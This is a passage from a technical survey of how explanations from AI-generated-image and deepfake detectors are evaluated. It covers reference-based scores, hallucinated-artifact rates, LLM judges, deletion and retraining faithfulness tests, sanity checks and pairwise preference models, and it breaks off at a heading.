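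A larger limitation is that the model doing the checking never sees the image. If the grain of the tabletop really does repeat, the detector loses points for reporting a genuine flaw that the reference omits. A detector also gains points for repeating any invented flaw in the reference.

### Fluent text about unseen generators

The two scores can catch failures that ordinary measures of text similarity miss. BERTScore, a common measure of this kind, represents the words of two texts as vectors and measures how closely they match, so it gives credit for synonyms. Narang and colleagues trained five models on their benchmark and tested them on images from generators both in and outside the training data. They also tested seven models without this training. The table shows one model from each group.

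| | LLaVA-1.6, trained: known generators | LLaVA-1.6, trained: unseen | GPT-5-mini, untrained: known generators | GPT-5-mini, untrained: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (F1) | 96.2% | 25.1% | 58.9% | 50.5% |
| BERTScore | 0.703 | 0.642 | 0.602 | 0.599 |
| EntityScore | 0.453 | 0.333 | 0.310 | 0.338 |
| EvidenceScore | 0.361 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.168 |

On unseen generators, most of the trained models dropped by about 0.05 to 0.06 in BERTScore, 0.08 to 0.12 in EntityScore and 0.11 to 0.16 in EvidenceScore. LLaVA-1.6's BERTScore fell by 9%, its EntityScore by 26% and its EvidenceScore by 45%. Its text still resembled a forensic report but contained far less of the evidence in the reference.

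Narang and colleagues describe this as a pattern across all settings, but their results support it only for the trained models. Six of the seven untrained models had a higher EntityScore on unseen generators than on known ones. The collapse in detection probably also explains part of the drop. A model that mistakes a fake for a real photograph will write about natural light and realistic texture, which can't match a list of defects. This makes it more striking that BERTScore hardly reflects the difference.

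GPT-5-mini was one of the four models that wrote the references, which they did while viewing the original photograph beside the fake. When it was given the fake alone, its EntityScore against those references was only 0.31, which suggests that seeing the original helps a lot.

### How far people agree on the evidence

To see how consistently people identify evidence, Narang and colleagues had five annotators independently explain the same ten fake images, with each original available for context. Their explanations had an EntityScore of 0.50 and an EvidenceScore of 0.44 when compared with one another, about as good a match as the two short texts about the mug.

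A system that describes a fake as well as a careful person would therefore score well below 1 against another person's reference, and a score of about 0.5 could already be as good as human work. The figures can be low even when the annotators don't contradict one another. One may have written about a shadow and another about the glaze, and both may have been right.

A system can also score higher than the agreement figures. Suppose every annotator mentions the crack and one further flaw that nobody else mentions. Any two of them then match with an EntityScore of 0.50. A system that mentions only the crack has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 against each annotator, so it scores 0.67. It scores higher because it leaves out the flaws that only one person would notice, including any that might settle a disputed refund. Researchers could reduce this effect by pooling several annotators' observations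 into one reference, so that a correct but unusual observation is more likely to match.

With only ten images, the true agreement could be noticeably higher or lower. The best trained model's scores of 0.46 and 0.37 on known generators also don't show that it has almost caught up with people. Its references came mostly from machines, and it had trained on thousands of explanations in the same style. A model trained this way can learn which flaws the reference writers usually mention, while people writing freely have no such guidance.

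### Boxes with descriptions

Agreement should be easier to reach if annotators tie each observation to a place. In *Interpretable and Reliable Detection of AI-Generated Images via Grounded Reasoning in MLLMs*, Ji, Yan and colleagues (2025) had people draw boxes around the flaws in generated images and caption them. According to Narang and colleagues, the resulting dataset, FakeXplained, has 8,770 images and about 47,500 pairs of image and explanation, or more than five per image. Because each caption belongs to a box, a researcher can use IoU to check where a system locates a flaw, and compare the system's description with the caption. She can also tell whether the system has described the right flaw but put it in the wrong place.

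Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, used a similar procedure. For each of 1,500 fake images, six trained annotators chose the types of defect from a list, drew boxes around the affected areas and added short descriptions. GPT-4o-mini then turned these notes into a continuous explanation. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This can't be compared directly with the 0.50 for free text, since kappa corrects for chance and EntityScore doesn't. But a fixed list removes one source of disagreement, because two people who see the same flaw will record it in the same words.

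People overlook most of a good edit, as Shang and colleagues' participants did, and boxes can't solve that problem. Kuckreja and colleagues told their annotators that each image was fake and, if it was an edit, gave them the editing instruction. This helps annotators find the right place, but it may also lead them to see flaws in an area they would have accepted in an ordinary photograph.

### Counting invented defects

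A moderator does more harm by quoting an invented defect to a customer than by overlooking a real one, so some researchers count invented defects separately. In *TriDF*, Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025) compiled about 5,000 pairs of real and fake images, videos and audio recordings. Human annotators recorded the artifacts in each fake from a fixed list that includes blur, flicker, impossible anatomy and unreadable text.

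A multimodal model then describes the artifacts in its own words. In one version of the task, Jiang-Lin and colleagues tell it that the sample is fake, and in another it has to decide that first. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compares the answer with the list and replies yes or no for each artifact. If *A* is the set of artifacts that the annotators found and *N* the set that the model named, two shares summarise the result:

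$$\mathrm{Cover}=\frac{|N\cap A|}{|A|},\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}=1-\frac{|N\cap A|}{|N|}$$

CHAIR comes from research on image captions, where it is the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the picture. Here it is applied to artifacts instead of objects. If annotators found four artifacts in a fake and the model names five, three of them correctly, Cover is 0.75 and CHAIR is 0.40. Cover is a form of recall, and CHAIR is one minus precision. Hal is the share of answers that contain at least one invented artifact. An untouched photograph has no annotated artifacts, so any that the model names are invented.

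The benchmark also includes multiple-choice questions with a scoring rule that discourages guessing. If *K* of *M* options are correct, each correct choice earns 1/*K* points and each wrong one loses 1/(*M* − *K*). A model that selects every option scores zero. Jiang-Lin and colleagues found that, among the models they tested, those that recognised artifacts well tended to be better detectors. But when a model invented evidence, its good perception no longer led to accurate verdicts.

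The fixed list makes answers easy to compare. But if the annotators missed a real defect, a model that finds it gets no credit for it and receives the same penalty as a model that invented one.

Kundu and colleagues measured how often explanations described an authentic part of a face as manipulated, using their dataset that labels the eyes, nose, mouth, eyebrows and skin as authentic or manipulated. FakeShield, an earlier system that explains its verdicts, classified 90.9% of the images correctly, only about three percentage points fewer than FORGE. But 36.4% of its explanations described an authentic region as manipulated, compared with 12.7% of FORGE's. The comparison favours FORGE because it was trained on this dataset, while FakeShield ran with its published weights. It still shows that two detectors with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often their explanations are wrong.

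Measuring word overlap would not have revealed the problem. BLIP-TI, a system built for the same dataset, wrongly flagged an authentic region in 41.2% of its explanations, more often than FakeShield did, yet its text shared more word sequences with the references than FakeShield's.

### Auditing justifications by hand

People can also check each sentence against the picture without any list or reference. Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) did this for six recent multimodal models in *Beyond Generation*. Each model judged five real portraits and five generated ones, five times each, and explained every judgment. The researchers excluded two of the planned 50 answers per model because Gemini 3's safety filter had blocked one of the real photographs. One researcher then compared the remaining 48 justifications from each model with the images.

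| Model | Correct verdict, reasonable justification | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 37 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 17 |
| Seed 1.6 | 29 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 20 |

The audit recorded no hallucinations, which is surprising given the rates in *FORGE*. Salamon and colleagues suggest that newer models may no longer have the problem, or that clean, studio-style portraits don't trigger it. Their definition could also explain the result, because they counted a hallucination only when a correct verdict was supported by a defect that doesn't exist. This excluded the 81 answers with a wrong verdict, whatever defects they cited. In the mug example, the same rule would exclude the case that hurts an honest customer most, in which the detector calls a real crack fake and gives an invented reason.

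The sample is also smaller than it looks, since each model explained the same ten pictures five times. If each picture is counted once, finding no hallucinations in ten is still compatible with a true rate of about one in four. Salamon and colleagues acknowledge that a single auditor may see what they expect to see, and recommend several auditors for future work. They also take the result as a sign of genuine forensic reasoning, but a check against the picture can't establish that, because a sentence can be true of the image without being the reason for the verdict.

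### Training a model to judge

Checking by hand doesn't scale to thousands of explanations, so Kuckreja and colleagues trained a model, DeepfakeJudge, to check them. They started from the explanations based on human boxes and notes, which they gave the top rating of 5. One language model wrote deliberately worse versions to match ratings of 1 to 4. A second model rated each version without simply accepting the intended rating. If the two ratings differed too much, the first model rewrote its text in response to the second model's criticism. The team then had every accepted text paraphrased five times so that the judge would not learn to recognise a particular style.

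They used about 20,000 of these examples to train each version of the judge. One version receives the image, the correct label and an explanation, and returns a rating with a short reason. The other chooses the better of two explanations. Neither needs a reference explanation, so a correct observation that no annotator made doesn't automatically lose points. But both require the correct label, real or fake, which a researcher has for a labelled test set but the moderator doesn't have for a new upload.

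The judge's ratings can also distinguish models that have the same text-similarity score. Six of the models Kuckreja and colleagues tested, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL-235B, had a BERTScore of 0.60, but the smaller of the two judges gave their explanations average ratings between 2.70 and 3.59.

A language model used as a judge may reward whatever sounds plausible. It may miss the same small visual details as the model it is judging, and so rate a confident but wrong sentence about a shadow as highly as a correct one. It may also prefer text like its own, a bias that Jiang-Lin and colleagues cite as a reason to use a language model only for matching artifacts to a list. This bias could affect the results in *XPlainVerse*, where Qwen3.5-4B computes EntityScore and EvidenceScore, and a trained copy of Qwen3.5-4B has the highest values of both among the models tested. The copy's lead is too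 small to demonstrate a bias, but using a different evaluator would have avoided this concern.

The main argument for using AI models as judges is that they agree closely with people. In Kuckreja and colleagues' test, the larger DeepfakeJudge model, with 7 billion parameters, chose the same explanation as human experts in 98.9% of pairs. Its ratings of single explanations correlated with human ratings at 0.95. Kundu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of their three raters on the 300 images. The correlations were 0.83 for truth to the image, 0.79 for specificity and 0.76 for helpfulness. Judges based on Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the systems in the same order.

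The 98.9% figure covers only the pairs on which two experts agreed, because Kuckreja and colleagues excluded the 10% on which they disagreed. On those excluded pairs, any choice by the judge would have matched exactly one expert. Including them would bring the judge's average agreement with an individual expert down to about 94%, still slightly more than the experts' 90% agreement with each other.

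The test was also fairly easy. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model without the special training, reached 99.4%. Many of the worse explanations in the data are deliberately bad, which makes them easier to pick out than the worse of two competent explanations from rival detectors. The correlations in *FORGE* have a similar weakness, because the systems ranged from very poor to good. When two systems had nearly equal human ratings, the judge ranked them in the opposite order.

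Agreement with people answers the objection only to the extent that people aren't swayed by plausibility themselves. *FORGE* offers some independent support, since FORGE also ranked first and the untrained PaliGemma2 last on the count of wrongly blamed regions. GPT-4o extracts the claims from each text for that count, but whether they are right depends on human region labels. A more direct test would pair a clumsy true sentence with a fluent false one about the same region, such as "no shadow by crack" and "the crack's edges dissolve into the surrounding glaze", and record how often the judge and the experts choose the true one.

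## The view that a good explanation shows what the model used

Region scores and checks on written justifications compare an explanation with the image, so an unchanged heatmap or sentence would score the same if someone replaced the detector with another that gave the same verdict. Researchers who put faithfulness first see this as the central flaw in these checks. A heatmap that is red over the crack, shown next to a score of 0.93, implies that the detector gave that score because of those pixels. Researchers can test this causal claim by changing the pixels and recording whether the score changes.

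*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with a handwritten 3. A map that colours the whole digit matches its outline perfectly but doesn't show what separates a 3 from an 8 or a 9. Some of that evidence is the absence of strokes on the left.

Faithful maps also expose faults. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a network whose output for a photograph of sheep included "cow". Their heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suspected that the training data contained few black sheep. A developer who sees this map knows which photographs to collect. By contrast, a true sentence about the missing shadow would not lead anyone to the PNG shortcut.

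American consumer lending law requires this kind of accuracy. A lender that turns someone down must state the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a lender could otherwise give a harmless reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. The harmless reason might even be true of the applicant.

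### Deleting what the heatmap marks

Suppose a detector gives the photograph of the mug a fake score of 0.90. A researcher paints over the region that the heatmap marks, and the score falls to 0.50. She restores the photograph and paints over a random region of the same size, and the score falls only to 0.85. The drops are 0.40 and 0.05, so the heatmap's advantage over random is 0.35. She needs the random region for comparison because damaging any part of a picture can change the score, even if the detector didn't use that part to produce the original score.

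The result of a single deletion depends on where she draws the edge of the marked region. Samek and colleagues avoided this choice by destroying the picture piece by piece, starting with the most relevant piece. Let *x*<sup>(0)</sup> be the original image, *x*<sup>(*k*)</sup> the image after *k* pieces are gone, and *f* the classifier's score. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop over all steps:

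$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big\rangle$$

Here *L* is the number of pieces, and the angle brackets stand for an average over many images. If the researcher splits the marked region of the mug photograph into three pieces, the scores might develop like this:

| Order of deletion | Start | 1 piece | 2 pieces | 3 pieces | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
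| Heatmap's ranking | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.238 |
| Same pieces, reversed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| Random pieces | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.025 |

The top two rows end at the same score, but AOPC is higher when the pieces that matter most go first.

Samek and colleagues tested 5,040 images from each of three collections. In each image, they replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. The best of their three heatmap methods was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. Heatmaps from plain gradients did worse than a random order on one collection.

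Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion curve follows the same idea but reports the area under the curve, so a low value is good. For their insertion curve, software instead starts with a heavily blurred picture and restores the most relevant pixels first, and a good heatmap makes the score rise early. They chose the blur because sharp-edged patches on a plain canvas can mislead the classifier. An oval patch, for example, may look like a balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

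The deletion and insertion curves can rank heatmaps differently. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps do better on deletion, while maps computed on a coarser grid do better on insertion, which helps to explain RISE's strong insertion results. The paper describes deletion as preferable because it starts from the real picture and stays close to it in the early steps, whereas insertion starts from an artificial canvas unlike anything the network was built to classify.

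### Evidence that is needed and evidence that is enough

"The detector relied on the crack" can mean that the score would fall without the crack, or that the crack alone would keep the score high. Shanklin and colleagues compare a measure for each meaning, both from research on text classifiers. If *s* is the score, *R* the marked part, *x*<sup>∖*R*</sup> the input without that part and *x*<sup>*R*</sup> the input with nothing else, then

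$$\text{Comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{Sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low on sufficiency, because sufficiency measures the loss that remains when only the marked part is visible.

Suppose the customer's edit left both a crack without a shadow and a smear in the glaze, and either one is enough for the detector to return 0.90. An explanation that marks only the crack has a perfect sufficiency score of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0 because the smear alone keeps the detector's score at 0.90 when the crack is removed. A customer who disputes the refusal may want to know whether the verdict depended on the crack, which comprehensiveness measures. A moderator who wants to send her supervisor a small crop that supports the verdict needs an explanation that scores well on sufficiency.

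Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Either measure can also disagree in this way with infidelity, which tests whether a heatmap's numbers predict how much the score changes when the input changes. They argue that none of these measures is the true one. A heatmap has no fixed meaning, so whoever tests it must first decide what it is supposed to mean and justify that choice by what people will use the heatmap for.

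### Attacking the marked parts of a deepfake

Painting over part of a face can distort a deepfake detector's result, because a grey patch on a cheek is itself a manipulation. In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work by Gowrisankar and Thing in which blanking or blurring regions sometimes made a detector more accurate on fakes. Tsigos and colleagues therefore changed the regions marked by the explanation with adversarial noise, small alterations that an algorithm adjusts until the detector returns the wrong label.

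They trained a detector on FaceForensics++, a collection of videos faked with four techniques from before 2020, and took 1,270 frames for each technique. Software divided each frame into about 50 segments and picked the one, two or three that a heatmap rated most relevant. An attack algorithm then tried random noise in those segments, kept whatever raised the detector's score for "real", and repeated this up to 50 times. Each step could change a pixel value by at most about 6% of its range. If a heatmap had found the segments that mattered to the detector, the attack should succeed more often and leave the detector less accurate.

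They compared LIME, RISE, Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM), SHAP and SOBOL. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the score among parts of the picture, and SOBOL estimates how much of the variation in the score each part accounts for. The table gives the detector's accuracy in per cent after attacks on the top three segments.

| Segments chosen by | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
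|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.8 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 92.4 |
| LIME | 24.5 | 48.4 | 55.9 | 19.7 |
| SHAP | 45.0 | 63.7 | 54.3 | 34.4 |
| SOBOL | 49.0 | 51.2 | 57.4 | 31.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 57.1 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 43.2 |
| RISE | 68.6 | 62.2 | 73.4 | 51.3 |

LIME caused the largest fall in 11 of the 12 combinations of technique and number of segments. But it had an advantage, because it scores whole segments and was given the same ones the attack used. For the other methods, Tsigos and colleagues had to average a heatmap over segments it wasn't made for. They also didn't attack random segments, so the table can't show how much of each fall any three segments would have produced.

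The ranking of methods also depends on how the test is set up. Gowrisankar and Thing explained why the detector accepted the real version of a frame, then attacked the same places in the fake. When Tsigos and colleagues repeated this on a smaller sample, SOBOL came first overall, and LIME went from the best of the five methods to the worst on DeepFakes videos. Tsigos and colleagues argue that users need an explanation of why a picture is fake, which is a good reason to prefer their version of the test.

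Adding adversarial noise to a region also tests a different claim from deleting it. Samek and colleagues wanted to count a region as relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score, and they deliberately avoided specialised changes. Tsigos and colleagues used noise designed to fool this particular detector. Their result shows which regions make the detector easy to fool, and these may not be the regions it used.

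### EviDet: a map inside the detector

All of these methods explain a detector from outside, after it has been trained. *EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds the map into the detector and trains the two together. It defines an artefact as a visible or measurable trace that may indicate manipulation, and evidence as an artefact that demonstrably supports the detector's prediction. The smear in the glaze is an artefact, but it is evidence only if the fake score depends on it.

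EviDet divides an image into 32 by 32 patches. A vision transformer turns each patch into a list of numbers, its features *f<sub>i</sub>*, and a small network gives it an evidence score *e<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1. The classifier then decides between "real", "fully synthetic" and "tampered" from a weighted average of the features:

$$F=\frac{\sum_i (1+e_i)\,f_i}{\sum_i (1+e_i)}$$

The map therefore affects the decision only mildly. A patch with an evidence score of 0 still has half the weight of a patch with a score of 1, so the formula alone would let the detector base its decision on patches that the map leaves dark.

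Zhang and colleagues discourage this with two tests during training. For each fake image that the detector already recognises, a "keep" test suppresses the features of patches with low evidence scores, and a "drop" test suppresses those with high scores. Apart from weighting factors, the training penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P_{\text{keep}}+\max\big(0,\;m-(P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{drop}})\big)$$

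where each *P* is the probability of "fake" and *m* is a required drop of 0.10, later 0.15. The penalty is small if the marked patches are enough for the verdict and the verdict weakens without them. These are sufficiency and comprehensiveness, turned into a training goal.

After training, the team applied both tests to several maps of the same detector, with the same number of patches for each map:

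| Map | Loss of fake probability when only marked patches remain | Loss when marked patches are gone |
|---|---|---|
| EviDet's evidence map | 0.065 | 0.788 |
| Attention map of the transformer | 0.074 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.263 | 0.176 |
| Random patches | 0.062 | 0.054 |

In the middle column, random patches do as well as the evidence map because the traces are so redundant that almost any selection of this size supports the verdict. Only the drop test clearly separates the maps. On individual images, 94.1% of the "fully synthetic" verdicts and 92.9% of the "tampered" verdicts passed both tests.

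A language model then writes the explanation. It receives the detector's features, verdict and evidence map instead of the photograph itself. For images that the detector calls fake, the system computes the probability of each possible next word fragment *v* twice, once with the map and once with the map set to zero. It then favours fragments that the map makes more likely:

$$s(v)=\log p_{\text{map}}(v)+\alpha\,\big(\log p_{\text{map}}(v)-\log p_{\text{zero}}(v)\big)$$

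A stock phrase such as "inconsistent lighting" gains nothing from this if the model would write it with or without the map.

On Jiang-Lin and colleagues' benchmark, this procedure, called contrastive decoding, lowered the hallucination rate (CHAIR, the share of named artefacts that annotators had not found) from 0.73 to 0.54. The evidence map was the same in both cases, so the fall came from how the system chose its words. The keep and drop training also mattered, since a version without it had a rate of 0.74 even with contrastive decoding. The full system still invented at least one artefact in 84% of its answers.

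Zhang and colleagues also asked 12 people to compare EviDet's explanations with those of SIDA-7B, an earlier system that detects and explains fakes. The participants saw 30 images and didn't know which system had written which text. Excluding ties, they preferred EviDet in 69.2% of judgements about whether the cited cues were present and relevant, and in 72.7% of judgements about whether the text described the forensic traces correctly.

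The hallucination rate and the blind comparison both measure whether the text fits the image. The keep and drop tests concern the detector, but Zhang and colleagues applied them to the map, not to the sentences. In one of their failure cases, a photograph with an edited stop sign, the map was strongest on the sign, but the text also cited the post and two pedestrians. A researcher could test such a sentence directly by suppressing the patches over the pedestrians and checking whether the fake score falls.

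### Can training make a map faithful?

The argument for training the map is that training changes the detector as well as the explanation. Adding the keep and drop tests raised EviDet's accuracy from 92.6% to 99.4%, so the network was deciding differently. If training makes a detector rely on the patches that its map marks, the map describes that detector correctly, even though the detector changed to fit the map. An explanation method applied after training doesn't change the network, so it can only try to describe what the network already does.

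A high score on the test is much weaker evidence for a map that was trained on it than for one that had never been. The table above compares a map trained on the test with a Grad-CAM map that wasn't. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison uses the setting their training optimises. They also include a map from a detector trained without the two tests, for which the loss on removal was only 0.040. But they tested this map on the detector trained with the tests, and there is little reason to expect one detector's map to describe another.

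The paper's appendix contains a fairer check, which applies the keep and drop tests to a detector trained without them, using the detector's own map. Removing the top 20% of patches lowered the fake probability by 0.404, while removing random patches raised it by 0.012, so the marked patches were needed for the verdict even without training for this test. Keeping only the top 20% lowered the probability by 0.553, while keeping a random 20% did not lower it, so the marked patches were not enough for the verdict on their own.

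Even a perfect result would not show that the detector used the pixels in the region the map highlights. In a vision transformer, every patch exchanges information with all the others before the map is computed, so the features at the position of the crack may contain information from the tabletop. Suppressing them shows only that the detector used those features. A map can also pass both tests when the detector relies on a shortcut. If compression marks in certain patches reveal the file format, the map should highlight those patches and the score should fall without them. The marks would then be evidence in EviDet's sense, although they don't show that anyone edited the photograph.

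### Pictures the detector never saw

Deletion has a weakness that the random control only partly removes. A photograph with a grey hole is unlike anything in the training data, and a network may react to the hole instead of the missing content. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they blanked 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained a new network on photographs with 90% of the pixels blanked, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed because it had not been trained on such pictures.

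ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests heatmap methods. A method ranks the pixels of every training and test image, software replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, and a new network is trained on the altered images. The further its accuracy falls, the better the method has located the useful pixels. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine heatmaps from several noisy copies of an image did much better.

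Retraining takes a lot of computation: Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. It also means testing a different network from the one that produced the heatmaps. *GANMEX* (2020) describes AOPC as measuring a particular model, and ROAR as indicating more about which features of the dataset are important. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't drop, the heatmap may be wrong, or the picture may contain the same information elsewhere.

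Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show how removing the marked pixels and retraining can reward an unfaithful map. If pictures have two pixels, of which only the left one predicts the label, and a poor model relies on the right one, a faithful map marks the right pixel. After that pixel is removed, a new network can still read the label from the left one, so the map gets a bad score. A map that always marks the left pixel gets a perfect score, although it contains no information about the model.

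The effect also appears with real photographs. Song and colleagues blurred finished heatmaps, which can't add information about the model because blurring doesn't use the model. The ROAR score still improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because blurred maps remove compact areas, which hides more of an object than removing scattered pixels. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy on bird photographs with half the pixels removed at random positions, but only 28% when a random rectangle covering half the picture was removed. A random control should therefore have the same shape as the region it is compared with. In the mug example, the figure of 0.85 means little if the heatmap marks one compact patch and the random deletion is spread over the whole photograph.

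EviDet avoids part of this problem because its classifier is trained on suppressed features, and the map explains that same classifier. Researchers who make their own local edits can instead paste the original pixels back over the painted crack and measure how far the fake score falls. The restored image is close to an ordinary photograph, but the test works only when an original exists.

### Maps that survive random weights

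A researcher can also change the model instead of the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps at every stage. This erases everything the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same can't have depended on that learning, however convincing it looks.

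Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even after the last layer had been randomised. Nor did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The signs of its values were scrambled almost at once, but a bird in the photograph remained recognisable in the map through many stages, so someone who judged by eye or looked only at the size of the values could have missed the change.

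Adebayo and colleagues found the maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training. Since a painted crack has strong edges, such a map may score well against the edit mask even when the network is untrained.

A companion test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels, so the network could only memorise the labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no rule connecting the digit's shape to its label.

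Researchers still use the weight test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps resemble edge drawings, and checks it on 100 photographs. Maps from the trained and the randomised network had an IoU of only 0.04, so edges alone do not explain the maps. But a map could pass the test by changing completely with the weights and still be wrong about both networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only alongside others because of published criticisms of randomising from the top layer down.

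The weight test can also provide a stricter control for deletion. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) reports that heatmaps from a fully randomised network still do slightly better on deletion than random noise, which suggests that the network's architecture alone steers them towards useful pixels. In the mug example, suppose the researcher deletes the region marked by a heatmap from a randomised copy of the detector, and the real detector's score falls from 0.90 to 0.60. Deleting the original heatmap's region lowered the score to 0.50. That is 0.35 lower than with a random region but only 0.10 lower than with the randomised copy's region, so only 0.10 of the drop would depend on what the detector had learned.

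## The view that a good explanation is the one people prefer

A heatmap can pass the deletion and random-weights tests and still fail to help the moderator, because she can't tell what the red patch means. People make explanations for other people, so on this view the reader is the right judge of quality. The natural test is then pairwise preference, in which evaluators show people two explanations of the same case, ask which is better, and count the answers.

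Much of what makes an explanation good has no formula. A useful sentence about the mug starts with the most telling flaw, leaves out trivial ones and names a spot that the moderator can check in a few seconds. A reader weighs all of this at once, but a computed score may miss it. In *ManipShield*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025) evaluated the explanations of eight multimodal models, including their own, by computing each text's similarity to a reference text and by having five experts rate the explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro came sixth on similarity but third with the experts, who gave it an average of 77.2, close to ChatGPT-4o's 77.5. ChatGPT-4o had drafted the reference texts, so the similarity scores may partly reflect how closely a model's wording matched ChatGPT-4o's. Their model, ManipShield, came first on both measures, with an average of 84.6 from the experts.

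Preference studies also don't require a reference text. *BusterX++* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that detects and explains AI-generated images and video, uses a preference study because no canonical explanation exists for such material. People who explain the same fake independently often name different flaws, but they may still agree on which of two explanations is better. Preference studies also work for fully generated pictures, where an edit mask is useless.

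### Choosing and rating

People also tend to find it easier to compare two explanations than to score one, and their choice doesn't depend on how strictly they score. Suppose two moderators rate explanations A and B from 1 to 5. The lenient moderator would give A a 5 and B a 4, and the strict one would give A a 3 and B a 2, so both prefer A. But if the lenient moderator sees only B and the strict one sees only A, B gets the higher score, 4 to 3.

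Researchers who collect ratings can correct for strictness by standardising each rater's scores. If rater *r* gives a score *x*, and that rater's scores have an average of *m<sub>r</sub>* and a standard deviation of *σ<sub>r</sub>*, the standardised score is

$$z=\frac{x-m_r}{\sigma_r}$$

After standardising, a 3 from a rater who averages 2 counts for more than a 4 from a rater who averages 4. This correction assumes that all raters saw explanations of similar quality. If one rater saw only bad explanations, standardising would make those explanations look average.

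Xu and colleagues removed outliers and averaged the remaining scores. This gets rid of careless answers, but it may not correct for a consistently strict expert. If all five experts rated every model, one expert's strictness would lower all the averages equally and leave the ranking unchanged. An expert who used the whole scale would still have more influence than one who stayed near the middle, and standardising would remove that difference as well.

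Ratings show how good people think an explanation is, which is lost when they only choose the better of two. The experts gave the model Ovis2.5 an average of 39.5 and LLaVA-1.6 an average of 26.8. In a pairwise study, Ovis2.5 would probably have won most of its comparisons with LLaVA-1.6, but its win rate would not have shown that the experts rated both models poorly. Pairwise studies also grow quickly as models are added, since eight models make 28 pairs.

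### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into one number for each competitor. It gives each explanation method *i* a positive strength *s<sub>i</sub>* and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so a researcher can set one strength to 1 and choose the others to make the observed results as probable as possible.

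Suppose A beats B in 60 of 90 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 90. A is then twice as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, so the strengths are 4, 2 and 1. The model predicts that A beats C with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, or in 72 of 90 comparisons, although nobody has compared the two. Researchers can rank eight models without comparing all 28 pairs if a chain of comparisons connects every model to the others.

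A result of 60 out of 90 is a win rate of 67%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67\times 0.33}{90}}\approx 0.05$$

The 95% range, about two standard errors either way, is 57% to 76%. The uncertainty adds up along the chain, so the predicted 80% for A against C has a range of about 68% to 88%. Both ranges assume 90 independent comparisons. If nine people each judge the same ten images, one odd image or one person with unusual taste affects many comparisons, so the true uncertainty is larger.

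The model also assumes that one set of strengths fits everybody. Suppose 30 moderators rank the explanations A, B, C, another 30 rank them B, C, A, and another 30 rank them C, A, B. A still beats B in 60 of 90 comparisons, and B still beats C in 60 of 90. But A beats C in only 30, not the 72 that the model predicts. Each moderator is consistent, but no single set of strengths can describe them all. Researchers would discover this only by comparing A with C directly.

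### What to do with ties

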